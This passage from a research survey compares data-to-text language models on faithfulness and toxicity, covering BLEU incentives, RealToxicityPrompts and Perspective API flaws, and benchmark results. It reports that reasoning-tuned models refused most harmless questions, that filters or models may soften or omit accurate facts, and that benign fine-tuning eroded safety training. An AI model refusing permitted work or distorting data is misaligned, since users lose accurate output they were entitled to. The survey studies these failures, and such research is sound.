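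The incentive matters more when the input runs out before the text does. If reference texts often mention a player's age or nationality and the triples don't, a model can leave the detail out or guess. BLEU turns out to have a confidence target of its own here. Take the 17-word description of Dolan and suppose that the only uncertainty is whether the reference begins with "Young". Adding the word scores 100 if the reference has it and 93.9 if not. Leaving it out scores 94.3 if the reference has it and 100 if not. Guessing therefore pays when

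$$100p + 93.9(1 - p) > 94.3p + 100(1 - p)$$

which works out at $p$ above about 0.52. A developer who selects models by BLEU is thus rewarding additions that are only slightly more likely than not to match the reference. Under a strict standard of faithfulness, no value of $p$ would be high enough.

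## Toxicity before alignment, after it and after further fine-tuning

Toxicity, unlike hallucination, lies in the wording itself, so researchers can test for it without giving the model any data to describe, and they nearly always test it that way. The usual test gives the model the first half of a sentence from the web and scores the completion. The results below come from open-ended prompts of this kind, not from tables or graphs, so applying them to data-to-text generation requires some inference.

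### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became the standard toxicity test. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range instead of sampling at random. They cut each sentence in two and kept the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts score at least 0.5 and count as toxic.

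The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. If $s_{ij}$ is Perspective's score for continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $n$ prompts, the two measures are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

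Expected maximum toxicity is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is toxic.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
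| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

All three are base models. GPT-3 was no less toxic than the GPT-2 in the table, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters. Asking for an encyclopedic style didn't help much either. CTRL, a model that takes a marker for the kind of text to write, still had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts when given the Wikipedia marker.

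GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so the rate for a single text is much lower. If every continuation has the same chance $q$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one among 25 is $1 - (1-q)^{25}$, which reaches 0.50 when $q$ is 2.7%. Prompts differ, so the true average could be higher than this, but it can't be lower. For toxic prompts, the same calculation gives 7.8%. The single-text rate is the relevant one for a system that writes one description of Marek Dolan.

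### Toxic text in the training data

Gehman and colleagues also scored WebText, the OpenAI corpus used to train GPT-2. Of its roughly 8 million documents, 4.3% had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the corpus. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's training documents had circulated in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive communities. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability.

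If the likelihood argument is right, a model should produce toxic text about as often as it appears in the training data, and two experiments support this. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. Training on non-toxic documents lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, while training on toxic documents instead raised it to 0.77.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, the web corpus used to train T5. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score as toxic, partly because its makers removed pages containing words on a blocklist. Without a prompt, the model's toxicity probability was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2. Welbl and colleagues then trained the same design on only the 22% of the corpus with toxicity scores of 0.05 or lower,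 which cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17.

Filtering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. It also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier used for filtering probably explains these differences between groups.

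### What the classifiers get wrong

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained Perspective to detect such comments using labelled examples from news sites and Wikipedia, and Perspective is less reliable on text from models. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its classification of 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. People also disagree with each other about what is toxic. Welbl and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, a measure of agreement interpreted like kappa.

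Perspective API makes systematic errors. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the classifier. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that the classifier flags African-American English and slurs that a group uses about itself too often, and hatred expressed without rude words too rarely. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

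Such false alarms matter more as models become less toxic, because they make up a larger share of the texts that are flagged. Welbl and colleagues had people rate continuations from their standard model and from versions with various toxicity filters. On average, the raters found the filtered versions less toxic. But after the strongest filtering, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the texts from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

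They found a similar problem with dialect. When the prompts were tweets, the standard model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations nearly the same average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10.

Even an unbiased classifier would raise many false alarms on text that is rarely toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If the texts are otherwise similar but only a share $\pi$ of them is toxic, Bayes' rule turns a score $s$ into the probability

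$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

In a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has a 16% probability of being toxic. If only one text in a thousand is toxic, the probability falls to 0.9%, and even that base rate may well be too high for restaurant descriptions. Anyone using such a classifier on data-to-text output would therefore have to read the flagged texts before reporting a toxicity rate.

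Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023, and the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored saved outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. A lower figure for a newer model may therefore reflect a more lenient classifier.

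The service used for these measurements ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help with historical comparisons but can't be used to score a new model's output.

### InstructGPT did what it was told

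Comparisons that score both versions of a model with the same classifier at the same time avoid drift. OpenAI made one when it introduced InstructGPT. It gave prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and to InstructGPT models of the same size, then scored the outputs with Perspective and human raters. OpenAI drew the prompts evenly across the toxicity scale, so the absolute rates are higher than in the standard test.

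| Instruction in front of the prompt | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | Less toxic |
| None | About the same |
| Produce toxic text | Much more toxic |

The human ratings confirmed Perspective's results in the top two rows. Alignment made the model better at carrying out instructions, including bad ones, but barely changed its tone when nobody asked for a change. This is expected, because OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they labelled the training data. A typical data-to-text prompt is a request for a description with no mention of respect, so it is closest to the middle row.

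A version of the model with instruction tuning but no preference training was the least toxic, but it was also the worst at continuing the prompt, and raters liked its answers least. The researchers suggest that it may have been writing very short or broken texts, and a model that writes almost nothing can get a good toxicity score.

### A harmless dataset that undid the improvement

Later developers did reduce toxicity by default, at least in small models. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared base models with the aligned versions their developers had released in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They then fine-tuned the aligned versions a little further on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers that covers tasks such as question answering and summarisation and has no deliberately toxic content.

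The test used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic.

| Model | Base | Aligned by its developer | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
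|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Alignment lowered the toxicity rate in all four models that have a base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it in five of the six aligned models, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B it reversed most of the improvement. The fine-tuning was light: one pass through the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

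The severe prompts account for much of these totals. On the random sample, Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate fell from 1.5% to 0.2% after alignment, then rose to 1.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly. The results by topic are less consistent. After alignment, Llama-2-7B's rate on prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15%, but there were only 100 such prompts, so the increase amounts to eight texts.

Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may undo a model's safety training, in which case its toxicity rate should drift back towards that of the base model. Or the model may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case different models should converge on a similar rate. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit the first explanation. But Gemma-2B ended well above its own base version, which the loss of safety training alone doesn't explain, and five of the six models finished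 between 5.8% and 7.3%, which fits the second. Compression may also have affected the rates. The names of most of the fine-tuned models suggest that they came from copies compressed to 4-bit numbers, and the study has no control for this.

The classifier in this study looks only for abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or gender. A text that calls Marek Dolan "a lazy disgrace to his club" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but probably wouldn't count as toxic here. Its rates are therefore not comparable with Perspective's.

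The toxicity of models that other people had fine-tuned and published was hard to predict. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, up from 1.1%. On the severe prompts, a German version of Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer toxic continuations than the original, while a Chinese version gave more. None of the published models came with safety results, so a user could only have discovered these changes by testing.

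### Measurements from 2026

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) also found lower toxicity in aligned models, this time measured with Perspective. The toxicity rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.3% in the base version and 2.6% in the aligned version on non-toxic prompts, and 98.8% and 62.8% on toxic prompts. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 21.7% to 4.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 99.5% to 79.3% on toxic prompts.

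They describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, which can't be right because an average of 98.8% doesn't fit the expected maximum of 0.84 they report for the same texts. The figures are probably shares of prompts or texts that exceeded some threshold. The comparison between versions still holds, but the absolute rates mean little.

Toxicity rates for aligned models depend heavily on the test. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that the aligned Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic responses to 39.5% of prompts in a deliberately harsh test, which used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Three other small aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families had rates between 34% and 38% in the same test. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was nearly ten times the 4.1% that Hawkins and colleagues measured for the same model.

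Many recent models are trained further to reason step by step before they answer. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared such models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the final answers but not the reasoning. The table gives expected toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of harmless moral questions that the models refused to answer.

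| Model type | Toxicity, neutral instruction | Toxicity, told not to be toxic | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 17.7 | 13.5 | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned on worked reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 31.4 | 20.9 | 15.8% |
| Trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | 20.3 | 13.8 | 32.0% |

The models fine-tuned on worked reasoning became more toxic and refused far more harmless questions. They also refused 74% of factual questions about 2023, so the training evidently did general damage. Training models to imitate a stronger one barely changed toxicity. Each row averages several models that may not all have had the same starting point, so small differences between rows are not informative.

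Together, the 2024 and 2026 comparisons show that developers' alignment lowers toxicity and that later training can unintentionally raise it again. They cover only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The commercial models that people prompt for data-to-text work in 2026 are much larger and have had more safety training, so the toxicity rates in these comparisons are a poor guide to theirs.

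### How toxic text could get into a description of data

No study appears to have measured toxicity in data-to-text output directly. Social bias has received a little attention. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) examines geo-economic bias, meaning bias related to a country's economic position, in texts that models write from charts. The four routes below are inferences from evidence on open-ended text and on hallucination.

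**Offensive words in the input.** A record can contain a crude nickname, a song title with a swear word or an abusive customer review. A faithful system will copy it, and training on faithful references makes copying more likely. The classifier would then be correct to flag the words, but the flag wouldn't be evidence of a fault in the model. Whether the phrase should appear is an editorial decision that someone has to make before the system runs. Comparing the flagged words with the input would separate copied words from those the model added.

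**Demeaning additions about a person.** If Dolan's triples say that he left Eastmere Town in March, a model might add that the club dismissed him for misconduct. Like "young", this is an unsupported addition, but its consequences are worse. Open insults should be rare because the prompt is a list of facts and the model's closest training examples are encyclopedia entries and news reports. A polite false accusation seems more likely, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score because it contains no rude words. LLM judges might also miss it, since the two that Priyanka and colleagues tested missed nearly all the unsupported additions that people found.

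**Stereotypes in biographies.** Models tend to fill gaps with whatever was common in their training text, and what was common differs between groups of people. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and Sun, 2021) comes closest to testing this. It tested three models on 23,679 openings for texts about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology, and most of the models showed more social bias than human-written Wikipedia text. Those models are old, but Kini and colleagues found that the problem can return after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. With neutral instructions, a judge marked 4.9% of responses to stereotyped statements as discriminatory before this training and 14.4% after it.

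A triple such as (Marek Dolan, nationality, Poland) could lead the model to stereotype Dolan. A single text that mentions his "work ethic" would not prove this. A test would have to change only the nationality or gender in thousands of otherwise identical records and compare what the model adds and omits.

A company that fine-tunes an aligned model on WebNLG or on its own restaurant records is doing much the same thing as Hawkins and colleagues did with Dolly. The dataset is harmless and the purpose is unrelated to safety, but the model could still lose some of its resistance to toxic prompts. The loss may not show in its restaurant descriptions, which will still resemble the texts it was fine-tuned on. The danger is greater if the same model also replies to customers' messages. This risk doesn't apply to the T5 and GPT-2 systems of 2020, which had not been aligned.

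### Refusing and softening accurate data

The opposite failure is a text so inoffensive that it no longer conveys the data. Such a text would still get an excellent toxicity score. Suppose Dolan's record also includes nine red cards and a ban for match-fixing. A model might refuse to write about a named person's misconduct, which amounts to omitting every triple. It might leave out the ban and keep the goals. Or it might write that Dolan "has had an eventful career", which replaces the omitted facts with a vague statement.

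The evidence for this is also indirect. Kini and colleagues recorded refusals of simple moral questions, not of requests to describe a record, but their results show that a model can refuse many harmless questions while becoming more toxic elsewhere. The closest evidence on softening is Zahraei and colleagues' work on document summaries, where preference training made models more likely to reverse claims on sensitive topics.

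Safety filters on the output could cause omissions too. One of Welbl and colleagues' methods generates up to four texts and keeps the first that a separate classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. In their tests, this reduced the standard model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05.

Suppose the input says that a woman founded a gay rights charity, and the classifier wrongly flags any text that mentions the charity as toxic. If the model omits the charity in 10% of its texts, the filter will pick a text without it whenever at least one of the four omits it. The probability of this is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, so the filter more than triples the omission rate without any change to the model. The omissions would mainly affect people whom the classifier already treats unfairly.

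## Fine-tuned, prompted and rule-based systems compared on standard benchmarks

An organisation that wants to generate text from its data can fine-tune a small model, prompt a large one or write rules by hand. Error counts from separate studies can't show which works best, because each study used its own data and its own definition of an error. Priyanka and colleagues ran two fine-tuned models and four prompted ones on the same graphs and scored them all the same way.

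### Six systems on the same graphs

The older fine-tuned model was T5-large, which has about 740 million parameters. The newer one was T5-Gemma2, whose encoder and decoder come from Google's Gemma 3 and have about 4 billion parameters each. The researchers trained all of T5-large's weights but tuned T5-Gemma2 with LoRA. The prompted models were Google's Gemma-4-31B, IBM's Granite-4.2-30B, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini over the more expensive GPT-5, which did little better in early trials. They switched off step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum.

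The test sets were DART and the 2017 and 2020 versions of WebNLG. They overlap because DART contains the 2017 version and the 2020 version extends it, so a result that holds on all three is weaker evidence than the same result on three independent test sets. The last two columns of the table below show the share of WebNLG 2017 texts in which each LLM judge flagged at least one faithfulness error.

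| System | BLEU, WebNLG 2017 | BLEU, WebNLG 2020 | BLEU, DART | Unfaithful, DeepSeek | Unfaithful, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (fine-tuned) | 58.6 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| T5-Gemma2 (fine-tuned) | 55.4 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.7 | 54.9 | 44.0 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 52.9 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 9.2% | 3.4% |
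| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 8.5% | 3.5% |

(T5-Gemma2 and Nemotron have the same BLEU score on DART to two decimal places, with the same confidence interval. That looks like a copying error, so one of the two scores is probably wrong.)

T5-large matched the reference texts best on WebNLG 2017, where it led on six of the eight reference-based measures and roughly tied on the other two. Results on DART were similar. On WebNLG 2020, Gemma-4-31B beat T5-large on all eight measures, though its lead in BLEU was within the margin of error.

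Both judges reversed this order, finding far more unfaithful texts from the two fine-tuned models than from any prompted one. The pattern held on the other two test sets. DeepSeek also found all three kinds of error (unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations) in 146 of T5's texts, compared with 20 to 46 for each prompted model.

A fine-tuned model learns the phrasing of WebNLG's crowdworkers from thousands of examples, while a prompted model sees only three. Given the triple (Austria, language, Austrian German), GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria." The three references put the same fact in a different order, so the sentence has little overlap with them. Across all the WebNLG 2017 texts, the reference-based measures correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.92, but with DeepSeek's faithfulness scores at only 0.06 to 0.36. T5's higher BLEU score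 is therefore mostly due to its phrasing being closer to WebNLG's.

### Larger graphs

Nearly a quarter of the WebNLG 2017 test graphs contain a single triple, and all the systems handle those well. The gap opens as the graphs grow. These are DeepSeek's verdicts:

| Triples | Graphs | Unfaithful, T5-large | Unfaithful, Nemotron | Omission, T5-large | Omission, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
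| 1 | 454 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 349 | 12.6% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 386 | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.2% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 363 | 23.7% | 11.3% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 265 | 30.9% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 or 7 | 45 | 22.2% | 8.9% | 28.9% | 6.7% |

Some increase in the error rate is inevitable, because each additional triple is another chance for an error. If each triple has the same chance $q$ of causing an error, a text about $n$ triples contains an error with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. Nemotron's 2.6% error rate on single triples gives a predicted rate of 12.3% for five triples, almost exactly what DeepSeek found. T5's 4.6% gives a predicted rate of 21%, but the actual rate was 31%.

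T5's omissions grow even faster. From its rate on pairs of triples, the formula predicts 13% for five triples, but the actual rate was 34%. Nemotron's omissions also exceed the prediction, at 6.8% against 3.5%, but its rate on pairs was much lower than T5's. Anders found the same weakness in T5 in 2021.

The bottom row covers only 45 graphs, so its apparent recovery means little. On those graphs, DeepSeek flagged faults in 56% of T5-Gemma2's texts and 20% of GPT-5 mini's. Gemma-4-31B's rate was at most 6% at every graph size.

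### What people found in 110 graphs

LLM judges miss most unsupported additions, so the human labels matter more than usual here. For the 110 graphs that Priyanka and colleagues checked, they break down as follows:

| Texts with | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Any faithfulness error | 14 | 9 |
| A contradiction, or an altered name or value | 10 | 0 |
| An unsupported addition | 3 | 9 |
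| An omission | 11 | 1 |

(The two kinds of faithfulness error come to 13 for T5, one short of its total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The difference between the totals of 14 and 9 could be due to chance. A paired sign test, which counts only graphs where one system failed and the other didn't, gave a p-value of 0.36. On this evidence the large prompted model isn't clearly more faithful overall, although on the full test set its error rate was about half of T5's by DeepSeek's estimate and less than a third by GLM's.

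The same test gives a different result when applied to particular kinds of error. T5 contradicted the graph or altered a name in ten cases and Nemotron in none, a split that would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The difference in omissions is also significant, with a p-value below 0.01. The difference in additions is less certain. Nemotron made additions to 9 graphs and T5 to 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.15 if the two systems never made additions to the same graph.

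The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. It included instructions to combine all the triples, which discourages omissions, and to express relations "in the most natural way". It ruled out explanations and commentary but didn't restrict the models to facts in the graph. On the full test set, the additions that the judges did catch included "official language" where the graph had "language", and "county seat" where it had "largest city". Fluent writers make this kind of slip, but the second example would mislead a reader who needs to know where the county government sits.

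Which system is better depends on how much the user can tolerate each type of error. Someone who has the data can spot a wrong number or a missing fact by comparing the text with it. A plausible extra claim is harder to check because the data can't show whether it is true.

### A rule-based system among language models

None of those six systems used hand-written rules, but the 2024 GEM shared task, a competition among research teams, included one that used only such rules. The human ratings appeared in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025), with a report by Sedoc and colleagues, who ran the task, and analyses by two of the teams.

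Each team wrote English texts from graphs of two to seven triples. Half the inputs came from WebNLG, and the other half were newly collected from Wikidata. At least two crowdworkers who had passed a training task rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. A high rating for omissions or additions means the text had few of them. In each cell, the first figure is for WebNLG inputs and the second is for Wikidata inputs.

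| System | Design | Omissions | Additions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompted Mixtral-8x7B | 5.75 / 6.03 | 5.50 / 5.81 | 5.96 / 6.12 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.72 / 5.42 | 5.47 / 5.00 | 4.69 / 4.18 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules, then fine-tuned and prompted Mistral-7B | 5.48 / 5.69 | 5.48 / 5.72 | 5.83 / 5.87 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.44 / 5.42 | 5.38 / 5.24 | 5.88 / 5.71 |
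| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Fine-tuned Flan-T5, then prompted GPT-4 | 5.33 / not entered | 5.62 / not entered | 6.21 / not entered |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 4.77 / 4.69 | 4.64 / 4.49 | 5.21 / 5.09 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then fine-tuned T5-base | 4.59 / 4.34 | 4.50 / 4.12 | 5.30 / 4.89 |

On the WebNLG inputs, the rules-only system was statistically tied with the best language models on omissions and additions, but it had the worst grammar of all seven systems. On the Wikidata inputs it was also less accurate than the best language models, presumably because its author had not written rules for all the new relations. One text about Marcus Aurelius in the task read, "He plays in Roman emperor and passed away in Vindobona." Sedoc and colleagues don't name the system that wrote it, but it reads like the result of applying a rule to a relation it wasn't made for.

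DCU-NLG-Small used a small T5 language model to polish rule-generated text. Its grammar was better than RDFpyrealb's, but it got the lowest accuracy ratings in the competition. The two systems used different rules, so the rewriting may not fully explain these differences.

The GPT-4 entry had a related problem at the start of its pipeline, where a fine-tuned Flan-T5 put the triples in order before GPT-4 wrote the text. The system had the best grammar and the fewest additions, but only a middling result on omissions. DCU-ADAPT-modPB examines the intermediate output and reports that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped triples before they reached GPT-4, but it doesn't count how often.

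SaarLST, which did best overall, prompted an open model with examples that shared relations with the input. *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task* (Jobanputra and Demberg, 2025) points out that even SaarLST's average rating of about 6 out of 7 leaves a "reliability gap". That is fair, but an average rating doesn't measure how often the system makes errors. Raters seldom give everything full marks, and a 6 may mean only that a sentence read a little oddly.

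There is some evidence that bad prose lowered people's accuracy ratings. Their scores for accuracy and grammar were strongly correlated, while the four LLM judges' scores were much less so. The judges also gave higher scores than people throughout. Across all inputs, they gave RDFpyrealb 6.78 for omissions, compared with 5.57 from people. They ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, but rated RDFpyrealb level with SaarLST on omissions, while people rated it clearly lower. If people marked clumsy sentences down for accuracy, the rules-only RDFpyrealb may have been more accurate than they rated it.

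### Human-written texts near the bottom

The raters also scored 180 of WebNLG's reference texts in the same way as the system outputs. These texts averaged 5.14 for omissions and 5.05 for additions, below five of the seven systems, including the rules-only system. Their grammar rating of 5.43 was higher only than RDFpyrealb's. In earlier WebNLG competitions, human texts had ranked in the first or second group.

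Sedoc and colleagues suggest that raters judge each text against the best ones they see, so the standard rises as systems improve. They also note that the crowdworkers who wrote WebNLG had to follow constraints that may have made their prose less natural. Whatever the cause, the references' ratings weaken the case for BLEU, which scores a text by how closely it matches them. The references were also rated worse for omissions than most of the systems, which may help explain why T5, trained on such references, omits so much.

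### True, false and invented facts

Each set of GEM inputs came in the same three versions that Axelsson and Skantze had used. Where the true version might say that Barack Obama was born in 1961, the false one has Lady Gaga born in 1961, and the invented one has a Wonyer Lator born in 4397. These are the average ratings for additions over both data sources:

| System | True | False | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
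| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

RDFpyrealb serves as a control. Its rules contain no learned facts about Lady Gaga that could interfere, so any drop in its ratings should come from the raters. Its ratings fell by 0.08 points on false data, while those of the other systems fell by between 0.28 and 0.57. The larger drops suggest that the language models wrote less faithfully when the data contradicted what they had learned.

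However, the control isn't perfect. Human raters also gave most of the language models lower grammar scores on false data, although swapping a name shouldn't affect a sentence's grammar. The LLM judges' grammar scores barely changed. Perhaps people rate fluent text more harshly when it is false, and RDFpyrealb was less affected because its text wasn't very fluent to begin with. If so, part of the drop in the additions scores also reflects this harsher judgment.

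### Two answers about size

Before prompting became the main approach, researchers compared fine-tuned models of different sizes to see whether larger ones were more faithful. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) tested 12 models from five families on five datasets and concluded that larger models may be less faithful. Later that year, Mahapatra and Garain tested the same families and datasets in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) and concluded that larger models are generally more consistent with the facts.

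The main difference is the measure. The earlier paper used BARTScore, which is the average probability that another model, BART, gives to each token of the text after reading the data. The later paper used four measures, including AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Here are the results on WebNLG for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BARTScore | AlignScore |
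|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.097 → 0.094 | 0.39 → 0.66 |
| T5 | 0.22 → 0.74 | 0.093 → 0.095 | 0.55 → 0.72 |
| BLOOM | 1.1 → 7 | 0.090 → 0.088 | 0.61 → 0.78 |
| OPT | 2.7 → 13 | 0.089 → 0.087 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 | 0.106 → 0.105 | 0.88 → 0.87 |

The later conclusion is better supported. The drops in BARTScore are tiny, and BART gives low probability to unusual wording even when the sentence is faithful. But the gains in AlignScore may be somewhat inflated, because Mahapatra and Garain switched from beam search to nucleus sampling for the later paper, which does more harm to a small model that spreads its probability over many wrong words. The gains also disappear by Llama 2.

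A small human check supported the later result. Three students looked for incorrect or irrelevant facts and, on DART, found them in 32% of texts from T5-base, 22% from T5-large and 17% from the larger Llama 2. These figures need some caution because the students rated 20 texts per model and dataset and settled each by majority vote, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, but most aren't.

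### One gap in scores and several possible causes

Nemotron contradicts its data far less than T5-large does, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from instruction alignment. Nemotron has had extensive alignment and T5-large has had none, but Nemotron also has more than 700 times as many parameters, was trained on newer and larger collections of text, and was prompted to do the task instead of fine-tuned for it.

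Separating them would require giving a base model and its aligned version the same graphs and worked examples, then fine-tuning both on the same data. Priyanka and colleagues didn't do this, and they leave fine-tuning a decoder-only model to future work. Some narrower comparisons help, though each has a flaw.

T5-Gemma2 is about ten times as large as T5-large and some six years newer, yet both judges found it less faithful. A larger, newer model is evidently not enough by itself to improve faithfulness. The comparison is flawed, however, because LoRA changed only a small part of T5-Gemma2, so it may have learned the task less well.

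In 2023, text-davinci-003 scored 20 BLEU on the WebNLG 2017 test set, and GPT-5 mini scores 52. Both models are aligned, so alignment as such can't explain the improvement, although better alignment might. Much of the improvement probably comes from giving GPT-5 mini a longer prompt and three examples. With the old one-line prompt, it made the same sort of mistakes as text-davinci-003.

Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OPT in the same way. Llama 2 scored 0.87 on AlignScore and OPT scored 0.81. The names they give for the Llama 2 models suggest that they used the base versions, in which case the difference comes from pre-training. But they also describe the Llama 2 family as trained with human feedback, so alignment can't be ruled out as a cause.

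RDFpyrealb is a rule-based system with no parameters, training or alignment, yet it was as accurate as prompted Mixtral on familiar relations. Alignment is therefore not necessary for faithful text. The language models add good grammar and can handle relations not covered by written rules.

Prior exposure to the benchmarks may also have affected the results. WebNLG's inputs and reference texts have been public for years, and Sedoc and colleagues assume that language models have already learned them. Priyanka and colleagues removed test items from their pool of worked examples, but they could not control what was in the models' pre-training data. A model that has memorised the references should match them more closely, so memorisation could have raised the prompted models' BLEU scores. It could also have helped them avoid contradictions, because the reference for a graph normally contains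 the correct names.

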